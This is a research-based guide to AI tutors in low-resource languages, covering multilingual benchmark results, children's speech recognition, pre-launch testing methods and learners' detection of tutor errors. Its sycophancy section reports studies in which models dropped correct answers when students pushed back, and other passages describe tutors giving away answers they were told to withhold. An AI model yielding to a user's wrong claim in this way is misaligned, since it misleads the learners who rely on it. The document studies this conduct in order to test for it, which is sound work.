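Even a language with plenty of text online may have little from classrooms. Gupta and colleagues read the Czech conversations from their tutoring test and found that models switched between formal and informal speech so often that it was distracting. They also suspected that the language of Czech classrooms hardly appears on the internet. Where publishers have put few textbooks online, an AI tutor is even less likely to use the teacher's term for "numerator" or "evaporation". It may instead use the English word, an invented one, or an everyday word with a slightly different meaning, and the pupil will not find that word in the exam.

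Native speakers can also disagree about what good wording is. Lundin and colleagues had two Swahili speakers, one based in Kenya and the other in Tanzania, compare the same pairs of explanations, and the two agreed only 41 per cent of the time. Regional differences may explain some of this, but much of the disagreement came from how they used the scale, since one called 51 per cent of the pairs a tie and the other never did.

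Pupils also often mix languages within a sentence. In the Delhi trial of a voice tutor for English practice, pupils switched to Hindi when they did not know an English word. The tutor was designed to allow this, but Shashidhara and colleagues found that it sometimes misinterpreted or blocked the Hindi. A pupil who asks for help and gets no answer may not ask again.

#### Children's speech

In the Delhi study, 23 pupils in grades 7 and 8 used the tutor over six days, and nearly all of them encountered speech recognition errors. Names, Hindi loanwords and accents caused the most trouble, for example when pupils added a vowel at the start of "school". These errors occur before the language model runs, so a better model would fix them only if it could guess the intended word from context.

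Ten pupils grew more positive in the first days and then became frustrated or had uneven sessions. These setbacks often coincided with recognition errors, slow replies or trouble with the microphone button. According to one observation, a pupil wanted to end the conversation quickly "because of misinterpretations". Network delays or system faults affected nearly half the sessions.

The tutor's English was another obstacle. It was instructed to use language at primary or middle-school level, but a readability formula rated its messages at US grade 12 and the pupils' speech at grade 2. Its turns averaged 29 tokens, compared with the pupils' five. Even so, many pupils became more confident. Among the 17 who took part for at least five days, the share of conversations in which the pupil asked a question rose from about 36 per cent on the first day to 65 per cent on the fifth.

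Shashidhara and colleagues did not test learning or calculate a word error rate, the usual measure of how many words a recogniser gets wrong. The tutor used Whisper-1, an older recogniser. The results therefore show which words and accents a buyer should try out, but not how often a current voice tutor would mishear a child.

### Four teaching tasks in seven languages

Gupta and colleagues tested whether six models could do parts of a teacher's job in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech, whereas most benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Command A. All are now old, so their scores are out of date, but the test is still one of the few that looks at teaching in several languages.

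In one task, the model saw a multiple-choice question and a pupil's wrong answer, and had to pick the misconception behind it from four options. In another, it had to pick the feedback that fitted the wrong answer. In the tutoring task, it tutored a weaker model playing a pupil with a wrong solution. The tutor knew the correct answer and had to lead the pupil to it without giving it away. In the last task, the model marked translations from 1 to 5, and passed if it gave a machine translation a higher mark than a copy with one word replaced at random.

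The tutoring score is 2*sa*/(*s* + *a*), where *s* is the share of conversations in which the pupil reaches the answer and *a* is the share in which the pupil does so without the tutor revealing it first. In Telugu, GPT-4o's pupil reached the answer in 77.5 per cent of conversations, but GPT-4o revealed it first in 40.5 per cent, so *a* was 37 per cent and the score was 50.1. In English, GPT-4o revealed the answer first in only 2.5 per cent of conversations and scored 94.7.

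| Language | Average of six models | GPT-4o, picking the misconception | GPT-4o, tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.9% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| Ukrainian | 67.8% | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| Arabic | 67.4% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Farsi | 66.2% | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Hindi | 63.1% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Czech | 55.3% | 96.9% | 43.8% |
| Telugu | 49.7% | 95.2% | 50.1% |

The averages exclude the translation task, which had no English version. They are low even in English, mainly because models doing the feedback task tended to choose the comment written for the correct answer instead of the one that addressed the pupil's mistake.

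The fall from 70.9 to 49.7 per cent does not measure the effect of language alone, because Gupta and colleagues used a machine translator to produce the test questions. They found the translations decent but harder to follow than the English, so a model may fail because a question is badly worded. This can be a serious problem. In the translation task, the Telugu sentences had the lowest quality scores, and Llama and Command A did worse than random marking would. If a translation is already poor, replacing a word may not make it look much worse.

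Other results suggest that bad questions are not the whole explanation. GPT-4o picked the right misconception for 95.2 per cent of the Telugu questions, so most of them must have been understandable. Its score also fell furthest on the tutoring task, which the researchers list as untranslated. The weaker model playing the pupil may have contributed to that fall, because it too had to follow the conversation in Telugu.

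The gap also depends on which models are tested. Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor Telugu average largely to Mistral Large and Command A, neither of which officially supported the language. In a recalculation from the published scores, these two account for about half of the 21-point gap, but the other four models still lost about 16 points on average. The Telugu average also includes runs in which the researchers translated both the questions and the model's instructions. With English instructions throughout, the gap across all six models would have been about 15 points. Developers can keep the instructions in English without drawback, since pupils never see them.

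### Scores on newer models

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) give a more recent comparison for school maths. They started from 248 word problems in nine languages and had native speakers check the wording. They then made five new versions of each problem by changing the numbers, and added an irrelevant sentence to some of them. A model that has memorised published problems should do worse on the new ones. The table shows the score on the original problems first, then the score with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence.

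| Language | Gemini 3.0 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0 → 93.2% | 96.8 → 88.0% | 95.6 → 77.6% | 89.1 → 86.5% |
| French | 90.7 → 87.2% | 89.9 → 84.2% | 89.1 → 69.9% | 89.5 → 84.0% |
| Swahili | 97.6 → 92.4% | 90.7 → 89.3% | 89.1 → 71.2% | 78.2 → 67.3% |
| Amharic | 87.5 → 83.0% | 71.8 → 70.1% | 71.4 → 55.1% | 42.7 → 33.6% |
| Igbo | 89.9 → 81.2% | 79.8 → 66.7% | 64.1 → 41.3% | 19.8 → 10.0% |
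| Yoruba | 86.3 → 80.9% | 74.6 → 68.9% | 44.4 → 31.4% | 26.6 → 14.0% |
| Twi | 77.8 → 69.1% | 46.8 → 37.9% | 18.1 → 9.3% | 5.6 → 2.2% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro, which pupils in Sierra Leone used late in their trial, did almost as well in Swahili as in English. In Twi, it got more than a fifth of the published test's original problems wrong and almost a third of the altered ones. The altered problems are a better guide for buyers because pupils' homework is unlikely to match the published test.

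Gemini 3.0 Pro scored seven points lower in French than in English, even though French has a great deal of text online. Some of that gap probably comes from the test itself, for instance from unclear wording. The test may also account for some of the gap in the African languages, so it is useful to compare them with French as well as English. Gemini's Igbo and Amharic scores are close to its French scores on the original problems but lower on the altered ones. Its Twi scores are much lower than its French scores on both.

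Xu and colleagues also switched off the models' extended thinking, or set it as low as possible. The models might score higher with more time, but these scores are a reasonable guide to a tutor that has to reply quickly and cheaply.

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B are open models, which a developer can download and run without paying a provider for each message. Both did well on the original problems in English. In Twi, Gemma solved fewer than one problem in five and Qwen about one in eighteen, a drop that a buyer would not see in an English demonstration.

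The newest figures for knowledge questions come from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers. The page gives each model's score on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, as a percentage of its score in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99.4 per cent of its English score in Hindi, 99.2 in Bengali and Swahili, and 98.5 in Yoruba. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 96.6 per cent in Hindi, 95.4 in Bengali, 94.0 in Swahili and 87.0 in Yoruba.

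A result like 87 per cent of the English score can make the increase in errors look smaller than it is. If a model answered 90 per cent of questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78 per cent correctly in the other language. Its errors would more than double, from 10 in every 100 questions to about 22. Anthropic also ran its models at the highest thinking setting, which a cheap tutor is unlikely to use for every message.

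The evidence for Yoruba is mixed. The knowledge scores suggest that the gap has almost closed, but the maths scores do not. The tests, models and thinking time all differ, so it is unclear which of them explains the disagreement. Anthropic's page lists 15 of the test's 42 languages, and Telugu, Igbo, Amharic and Twi are not among them. The weak 2025 results for Telugu may well be out of date, but neither of these newer sets of scores includes the language.

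None of these scores measures the hallucination rate, the share of replies in which a model invents a fact. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may still make something up when a pupil asks an open question in Yoruba.

### Why a right answer may come with a poor explanation

Qwen 3 32B solved 78.2 per cent of the original Swahili problems in the *MGSM-Pro* test when instructed to reason in English. Lundin and colleagues gave the same model almost the same problems but instructed it to explain each step in Swahili, and it solved 32.0 per cent. They also used stricter rules, limiting the length of the reply and rejecting any answer in the wrong format, even if the only fault was an added dollar sign. Part of the 46-point difference must come from those rules, but a tutor that teaches in Swahili has to do the harder task of explaining each step in that language.

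To improve on this, Lundin and colleagues trained their own model, Fikiria, on the Swahili problems they had translated. Training rewarded it for correct answers and for wording similar to a reference solution in Swahili. Fikiria scored 79.2 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for GPT-4o under the same strict rules. But when the two Swahili speakers compared 54 pairs of solutions without knowing which model had written them, they preferred GPT-4o's overall, by an estimated 24.5 percentage points. When they chose Fikiria, it was usually for its better Swahili, while they chose GPT-4o for clearer explanations and better reasoning. A buyer who looked only at the maths scores would therefore have picked the model whose explanations the judges liked less. The size of the preference is uncertain because the sample was small and both judges were co-authors.

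Producing text in a language seems to be harder for models than understanding it, and a tutor has to produce text in every reply. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0, an older model, could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. For the models in the report, translating from English or French into African languages was notably harder than the other tasks.

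Explaining grammar is harder still. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested whether models could analyse sentences in African languages by finding the word that each word depends on and naming the relation between them. Given one worked example, Gemini 3.1 Pro got both parts right for about 52 per cent of words on average, and GPT-5.2 for about 40 per cent. These scores suggest caution about a tutor that explains the grammar of a pupil's own language. They do not show that the models write bad sentences, since many fluent speakers could not do this exercise either, because it uses linguists' labels.

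#### Training a tutor for ten African languages

Belay and colleagues tried to make small models better at teaching Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Lingala, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Yoruba and Zulu. They collected 194,792 dictionary entries, which native speakers checked, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn entries into sample conversations between a learner and a tutor. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on this material, along with pairs of good and bad replies. GPT-5.2 scored the models' answers for following the request, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Llama's average score rose from 58.5 to 69.9 per cent, and Gemma's from 59.9 to 65.9 per cent.

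The method is promising because many languages with little text online have a dictionary. But these tutors teach African languages to English-speaking beginners and explain things in English, so the scores don't show how well a model would teach science to a Hausa-speaking child in Hausa. GPT-5.2, the judge, may also miss some errors in languages whose grammar it analyses poorly, so a buyer should want marks from native speakers as well.

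Belay and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained further on text in African languages. These did worse than ordinary models, perhaps because the task required explanations in English. The best of them, AfriqueQwen-14B, averaged 40.5 per cent. Lundin and colleagues built Fikiria on a model from the same family, which solved only 27.2 per cent of the Swahili problems before they trained it for maths. Training on more text in a language seems to provide a good foundation, but a model still needs training or instructions for the teaching task.

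#### Hints in English or in the pupil's language

A developer also has to decide which language a tutor should give hints in. Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, using language models as both pupil and tutor. A small pupil model attempted a maths problem. If it failed, a tutor model received the wrong attempt and the correct solution and wrote a hint, and the pupil model tried again. The researchers combined 11 languages, two pupil models, two languages for the pupil's instructions, two tutor models and four ways of producing the hint, for a total of 352 settings.

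The reported gain is the rise in correct answers divided by the number correct before the hint. This makes gains look larger for pupils who start with low scores. Going from 10 correct answers to 14 is a gain of 40 per cent, while going from 80 to 84 is a gain of 5 per cent, although pupils got four more answers right in both cases. Larger percentages for low-resource languages therefore do not mean that tutoring works better in them.

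In Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, English hints from the larger tutor (Llama-3.3-70B) raised the pupil models' scores by an average of 40.5 per cent when the pupils' instructions were in English. When Google Translate put the same hints into the pupil's language, the gain was only about 11 per cent. With instructions in the pupil's language, the gains were about 20 per cent for English hints and 12 per cent for translated ones. The translation may have damaged the hints, or the pupil models may have understood English better.

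The smaller tutor, Llama-3.1-8B, was more likely to give the answer away in these four languages. When its instructions and hints were in the pupil's language, up to 8.3 per cent of its hints contained the answer, compared with at most 2.2 per cent for the larger tutor. In languages with more text, the smaller tutor's figure was at most about 1.4 per cent.

These experiments cannot show which language is best for children. The pupil models had learned from far more English than Telugu or Swahili, while a child in a Telugu-medium school may read Telugu well and English hardly at all. The results are therefore not a good reason for developers to choose English hints for children.

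## How to test a tutor in the learners' language before launch

Benchmark scores measure a model on somebody else's questions, without the instructions and lessons that a particular tutor adds. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend checking each teaching task in the learners' language before launch. Testers draw questions from the local curriculum, and teachers who speak the language write or check them. The testers then put the questions to the finished tutor in both the learners' language and a comparison language, and people mark the replies. A few hundred questions are enough to find a large gap between the two languages.

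### Building the item set

An item is one question with a list of acceptable answers. The topics come from the syllabus for the grade, and most of the questions come from past exams and pupil books. Fab AI, which led the evaluation in Sierra Leone, has built two test sets from such material in lower-income countries, and many of the draft items were faulty.

*Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about shapes and patterns from primary-school exams in Zambia and India. Three people answered each question independently. Although all the questions came from real exams, the researchers dropped 34 on which no two people agreed and 10 with damaged images or other faults, about 6 per cent of the total. They left photocopying marks on the other 701 because a pupil's photo of the page would show them too. The best model in January 2026,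 Gemini 3.0 Flash, answered 78 per cent correctly, while all three people agreed on 94 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a tutor that accepts photos of diagrams needs separate test questions with diagrams.

The other set tests what a model knows about Swahili, such as how many sounds the letters "dh" stand for in *fedha* ("money"). Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, used language models to extract facts from Kenyan curriculum documents, teacher guides and pupil books, and to draft questions. An education expert and then a Swahili-speaking literacy specialist reviewed the last 150 questions and dropped 15 that repeated other items, gave away the answer or had more than one defensible answer. The Swahili speaker's edits mostly added correct answers that the models had left out and that the test would otherwise have marked wrong.

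To estimate a single tutor's error rate, testers need easy and hard questions in roughly the proportions that pupils will meet. Lelièvre and colleagues removed 85 of the 307 draft Swahili questions because all ten models in a trial run got them right. Removing easy questions helps to rank models, but it makes a tutor look worse than it would be in class.

### Having speakers of the language write the items

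Translation and scoring errors can make a model look worse in a language than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English on 250 school maths problems. Some of the human translations were wrong. In the German version, "every second glass" at a reduced price had become "each additional glass", which changes the answer. The program that extracted the models' answers also read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. After the researchers corrected both kinds of error, the French gap was 1.2 points.

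Correcting the test raised Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali from 45.2 to 91.2 per cent, mainly because the original scoring program had not handled Bengali numerals. Some gaps between languages were real, however. On the corrected test, the small model GPT OSS 20B scored 81.2 per cent in Swahili, compared with 99.6 per cent in English.

Machine translation adds further errors. *PolyMath* (2025), a maths test in many languages, started from draft translations by GPT-4o. Maths specialists listed the terms that had to be translated correctly in each problem, and language specialists then corrected the drafts. They found enough mistakes to conclude that machine translation alone would make the test unreliable.

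It is safer for teachers to write the items in the learners' language first and then translate them into English, using the terms that pupils see in lessons and exams. A second teacher should answer every item in both languages without seeing the accepted answers. If the two teachers' answers differ, the item probably needs rewording. This is feasible even for languages with little text online. For *Afri-MCQA*, a test about African cultures, native speakers wrote roughly 500 items per language, and coordinators who spoke the language checked each one, according to MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*.

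### Testing the tutor that pupils will use

The test has to use the same model version, instructions, stored lessons and filters that pupils will get. Instructions and marking rules can change a score considerably. GPT-4o solved 68.0 per cent of the Swahili maths problems when Lundin and colleagues used a fixed prompt and strict format rules. It solved 78.8 per cent of the same problems when earlier researchers chose the best prompt for each model.

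Using a smaller model can change the result much more. Among models costing at most $0.10 per million tokens, the best in Lelièvre and colleagues' test was Qwen3.7 Flash, which scored 96.4 per cent in English and 69.6 per cent in Swahili. The best model small enough for a phone or tablet, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 91.7 and 51.9 per cent. These Swahili scores are probably too high, because the questions about Swahili were in English. Phones would also need a compressed copy of the model, which tends to be less accurate than the full version tested, so a tutor meant for a cheap handset should be tested on that handset.

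Testers should send the items through the channel pupils will use, such as the WhatsApp number or the voice line, and start a new conversation for each item. Replies vary, so it's worth sending at least some items several times to see whether the answer changes. Testers should also record the model version and repeat the test after an update, such as the one partway through the Sierra Leone trial.

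#### Questions as pupils write and say them

Exam questions are tidy and pupils' messages are not. Each item should therefore have a few untidy versions, ideally copied from real messages or written by pupils. This invented example asks for three quarters of 20 in Hausa:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Standard | *Nawa ne kashi uku cikin huɗu na 20?* |
| Misspelt, without the special letter ɗ | *nawa ne kashi uku cikn hudu na 20* |
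| Mixed with English | *nawa ne three quarter na 20* |
| Incomplete | *3/4 na 20* |
| Spoken | A child's recording, made in a classroom |

Testers should score the untidy versions of the test items separately from the standard ones. If the tutor gets 86 per cent of the standard items right but only 70 per cent of the misspelt ones, the second figure is closer to what pupils will experience. The test should also include some messages that are too incomplete to answer, which the tutor passes by asking what the pupil means.

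Spoken test questions matter most for a voice tutor. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) includes the same questions in English and in African languages, as text and as speech. When native speakers asked open-ended questions about pictures in an African language or aloud, open models answered almost none correctly.

Counting wrongly transcribed words is a poor substitute for checking the tutor's reply. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) reports a human review of a speech recogniser's apparent errors in Hausa. Several were only differences in spelling, such as *makaroni* for *macaroni*, or in the use of special letters. These would rarely confuse a tutor. But if the recogniser transcribes a child's *sha biyu* (twelve) as *sha biyar* (fifteen), that one wrong word changes the question the tutor answers.

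### Five tasks to score separately

| Task | What the tester sends | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | The question alone | The final answer is right, in any acceptable form |
| Explaining | A request for help with the method | Two teachers find it correct and clear enough for the grade |
| Marking | The question with a pupil's answer | The tutor accepts a right answer and rejects a wrong one |
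| Diagnosing | A wrong answer with the pupil's working | The tutor identifies the mistake the pupil made |
| Holding to a correct answer | An objection from a pupil who is wrong | The tutor keeps the answer and explains why |

A tutor can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. The models in *MalruleLib* (2026) solved 65.7 per cent of maths problems. When they had to work out a pupil's faulty method from an example and predict the wrong answer it would give on a different kind of problem, they were right 40.5 per cent of the time. Predicting that answer is harder than naming the mistake, so models might score higher on a diagnosis test, but a test of solving cannot replace one.

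To test marking, the test set needs plenty of wrong answers, preferably from real exam scripts. In the Munich statistics exam, Herklotz and colleagues found errors in about 11 per cent of GPT-4's feedback on wrong answers but in less than 3 per cent of its feedback on right ones. A test made up mostly of right answers would have missed most of the problem. *DICE* (2026) warns that models have particular trouble judging answers that are long, partly correct or fluently written, so the set should include some of each.

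Testers should report separately how often the tutor accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. If half the answers are right, a tutor that accepts every answer still scores 50 per cent for overall marking accuracy.

Testers should also write down what counts as a pass before they see any replies. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), small open models tutored simulated pupils, who then tried a new problem. The pupils' success rate was 42.1 per cent when only an exact match with the stored answer counted, and 81.3 per cent when an AI judge that the researchers had calibrated against people scored the same conversations.

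### Holding to a correct answer when a pupil disagrees

Language models tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured this in a simulated classroom by giving five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, many on school and university subjects, under five conditions. In one, the student only asked the question. In the others, the student suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, hesitated between the right answer and a wrong one, or hesitated between two wrong ones.

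The student's suggestion raised or lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, changed most. On one question, it gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7 per cent when the student made no suggestion, but gave C a probability of 98.9 per cent when the student asked whether the answer was C. Across all the questions, GPT-4.1-nano switched to an answer the student had mentioned 18.8 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 4.4 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Students who know least are the most likely to suggest a wrong answer, so they would get the worst help.

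Those models are now old, and Arvin's students made a suggestion but never insisted on it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested insistence on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back. Both tutors gave way in about 14 per cent of the conversations, but to different kinds of pressure:

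| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| "My notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| "Please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced jargon that does not fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The true rates may be higher. Two AI judges scored the replies, and the researchers reviewed every reply on which the judges disagreed. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that the tutor had given way in 10. If that sample is typical, the overall rate is closer to 23 per cent.

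Both studies used English, so a tester has to write new objections in the learners' language. A pupil in Kano might say that the teacher taught it differently, or just repeat the wrong answer. Each item also needs a version in which the pupil asks neutrally, so that the tester can count how often the objection changed a correct reply. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on engineering problems and found that they differed most in whether they would confirm a correct solution that the student wrongly disputed. But it had no neutral version, so it could not separate errors caused by the student's objection from ordinary marking errors.

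The test should include some items in which the pupil's objection is correct. Otherwise, a tutor that never changes its answer would pass every item, even though it would reject a valid method that is missing from its stored solution.

### How two raters score explanations

People need to check the tutor's explanations, and two readers often disagree. In a study by Lundin and colleagues, two Swahili speakers compared explanations and agreed only 41 per cent of the time, even though they had first practised on separate examples. In a smaller check of translations, one speaker gave marks from 90 to 100 and the other from 70 to 100, so their marks were not directly comparable.

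Yes-or-no questions avoid some of this trouble. For each explanation, the raters can answer four:

- Is every statement correct?
- Do the steps lead to the answer?
- Would a pupil in this grade understand it?
- Does it use the words that pupils meet in lessons and exams?

Two raters should score the tutor's explanations. Both should know the variety of the language that the pupils speak, and at least one should teach the subject. They practise on about 20 explanations, discuss their differences, and then score the rest separately. When a rater answers no to a question about an explanation, they underline the sentence that led to that answer.

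The simple rate of agreement can be flattering when most explanations are good. Suppose, as an invented example, that two raters read 100 explanations. They both pass 80, both fail 8, and disagree on 12, with each rater failing 14 in all. They agree on 88 per cent. But two raters who each failed 14 at random would agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

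κ = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.50, the raters should probably discuss the rubric again before they score more.

To settle a disagreement, the two raters first compare the sentences they underlined, since one may have missed an error. If they still disagree, a third teacher decides without knowing who gave which score. Testers should keep the original scores and the disputed explanations, which may contain many of the errors. When Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 replies on which their AI judges had disagreed, they concluded that the tutor had given way in 520. If a word is normal in one region and confusing in another, the raters should judge it for the region where the tutor will launch.

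### Comparing English and Hausa item by item

The next figures are invented. A tutor answers 300 items in English and the same 300 in Hausa:

| | Right in Hausa | Wrong in Hausa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 252 | 33 | 285 |
| Wrong in English | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 258 | 42 | 300 |

The tutor is right on 95 per cent of the items in English and 86 per cent in Hausa, a gap of 9 points. Only the items with different results in the two languages contribute to the gap. If *b* is the number right only in English, *c* the number right only in Hausa, and *n* the number of items, then:

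gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (33 − 6) / 300 = 0.09

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(39 − 2.43) / 300 ≈ 0.020

95% interval = 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.020, or about 5 to 13 points

The tutor is therefore almost certainly worse in Hausa on questions like these. Its errors nearly triple, from 15 to 42. The interval assumes that each item is a separate question, so five versions of one fractions problem should not count as five items.

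A teacher should next read the 33 items that the tutor got right only in English. Some may have unclear Hausa wording, and those need correcting and rerunning in both languages. If the tutor misunderstood the same term in many of the others, the developer may be able to fix them together by adding that term to the tutor's instructions. The developer should then test the change on new items, because a tutor adjusted to fit these 33 will do better on them.

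### Why a good score can be misleading

A high average can hide a weak topic. Suppose that 30 of the 300 items are about fractions and the tutor gets 15 of them right in Hausa. If it gets 243 of the other 270 right, or 90 per cent, its overall score is still 86 per cent. With only 30 items, the 95 per cent interval for fractions is wide, from about 32 to 68 per cent, but it is low enough to show a serious problem. With only five items on fractions, a tester could easily have missed the problem.

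The questions may also be in the model's training data, since past exams and their answers are often online. Testers can change the numbers in old questions, as Xu and colleagues did, and add new questions that teachers have kept private. To keep its questions out of training data, Fab AI publishes only 20 samples per language from its Swahili and English tests.

Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. The better cheap models scored about 40 per cent on the Zambian and Indian exam questions. If they guessed whatever they couldn't answer, they could answer only about 20 per cent. Pupils mostly ask open questions, so most test questions should be open too.

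An AI judge can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but it may be weak in the learners' language. *BabelJudge* (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, choose the better of two replies, then choose again with their order swapped. In Swahili, it picked the same reply only 48 per cent of the time. Even a consistent judge can disagree with people. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an AI judge flagged problem passages in Hausa stories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its repeated runs was 0.82, but the overlap with the passages people flagged was only 0.08, or 0.20 with credit for partial matches. The people also disagreed considerably among themselves, so some of that gap comes from the task itself.

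Stronger panels of AI judges may do better. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score from three AI judges correlated with the average from three people about as strongly in low-resource languages (0.78) as in high-resource ones (0.80). This result is a good reason to try a panel, but it may not carry over to, for example, Hausa explanations of fractions. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that researchers sometimes check a judge only in English and then use it in other languages. Before relying on an AI judge, testers should compare its scores with teachers' scores on perhaps 100 replies in the learners' language, including enough bad replies to show whether it catches them.

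## How often learners notice a tutor's errors, and what follows

Testing before launch reduces a tutor's errors, but some will still reach learners, who seem to notice few of them. Learners are especially likely to miss an error when the tutor accepts their wrong answer. Teaching them to check the tutor's answers might help, though there is little evidence for this.

### An experiment with planted errors

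The reporting rate of about 15 per cent mentioned earlier comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as they chose. They also had a textbook and a search engine. They could report problems using a button under each reply, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

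Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for a group whose chatbot made no errors, according to Stevens News. Part of this gap may come from learners copying wrong answers that they might not remember the next day. But Li and colleagues found that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered participants' belief in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so these conclusions depend partly on how well the statistical model accounted for other differences between learners.

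Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. When the chatbot was wrong, practice scores fell more among women and among people who knew less about the subject.

Most of these differences are a concern for poor schools. Pupils who share a school tablet may never have used a chatbot, and so never have learned how one goes wrong. Pupils who are taught in English but speak another language at home may be so busy working out what a sentence means that they don't ask whether it is true. A tutor in their home language would remove that difficulty, but would probably make more errors. Low prior knowledge may matter most, because many of these pupils are behind the level the curriculum assumes. In the Sierra Leone trial, the weaker pupils gained least from Gemini.

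### Why beginners cannot easily check an answer

The easiest way for a learner to check an answer is to compare it with what they already know. Some participants in the statistics experiment checked answers only this way. That works for an expert, but a beginner is asking because they lack that knowledge.

Suppose a tutor tells four pupils that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The first has never added fractions and has no reason to object. The second already adds the numerators and denominators separately, so the answer confirms the mistake. The third uses a different wrong method and objects, but would also have objected to the correct answer, 5/6. Only the fourth, who can already add fractions and so needs the tutor least, recognises the error.

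In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students said they most often caught errors in coding and other technical topics, which they knew well. The paper also cites a study in which medical trainees detected AI errors with 55 per cent accuracy overall and 44 per cent in complex cases. A 13-year-old starting algebra is unlikely to detect errors more accurately than those trainees did.

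Trust makes the problem worse. Participants who were new to statistics sometimes assumed that the chatbot knew better, and participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also found that when a chatbot gave a wrong answer to people using it to search for information, those who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer. Knowing more about chatbots made people more likely to reach it.

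A class that doubted its tutor more would catch more errors but would also reject more good explanations. Suppose that a tutor gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and that pupils doubt 15 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones. They will doubt about 8 wrong answers and 48 right ones. Because only about one doubt in seven will be correct, pupils need a way to tell wrong answers from right ones.

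### When the tutor accepts a wrong answer

How often learners notice an error also depends on whether it is in their favor. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied this in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. Students described in plain English what short pieces of code did. A program marked each description right or wrong and then displayed model answers. The researchers set the program to pass every answer to two questions and fail every answer to two others. Students then answered slightly altered versions of all the questions. Some took part in an online survey and others in an interview.

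In the survey, students had an estimated 16 per cent chance of getting the altered question right if the program had accepted their wrong answer, compared with 37 per cent if it had rejected it. The gap was smaller in the interviews, at 29 against 40 per cent. Many students skimmed or skipped the model answers after the program marked their own answer right. Others read them and decided that their wrong answer was close enough. Students whose wrong answer had been accepted got the altered question wrong in 91 cases, and in 55 of these they repeated their original mistake or made more.

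Those repeated mistakes are close to errors the program taught. The students made them first, but by accepting them the program removed a reason to correct them. One interviewee, who got every question wrong, admitted to not knowing enough to tell whether the program was right and accepted its marks by default.

Marking a right answer wrong did no clear harm in the interviews, but in the survey it cut the chance of a correct later answer from 67 to 36 per cent. In 22 of the 23 cases where students then got the altered question wrong, their answers still showed that they understood the code. They had often reworded a good answer until it was too vague. A tutor that rejects right answers can therefore cause students to lose marks even when it doesn't teach them a false idea.

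In the survey, students who expected an A noticed about 18 per cent of the cases where the program marked a wrong answer as correct, while the others noticed about 28 per cent. The stronger students may have been more confident in their wrong answers. So prior knowledge helps learners question a strange statement, but it may not help when the tutor praises a mistake they already believe.

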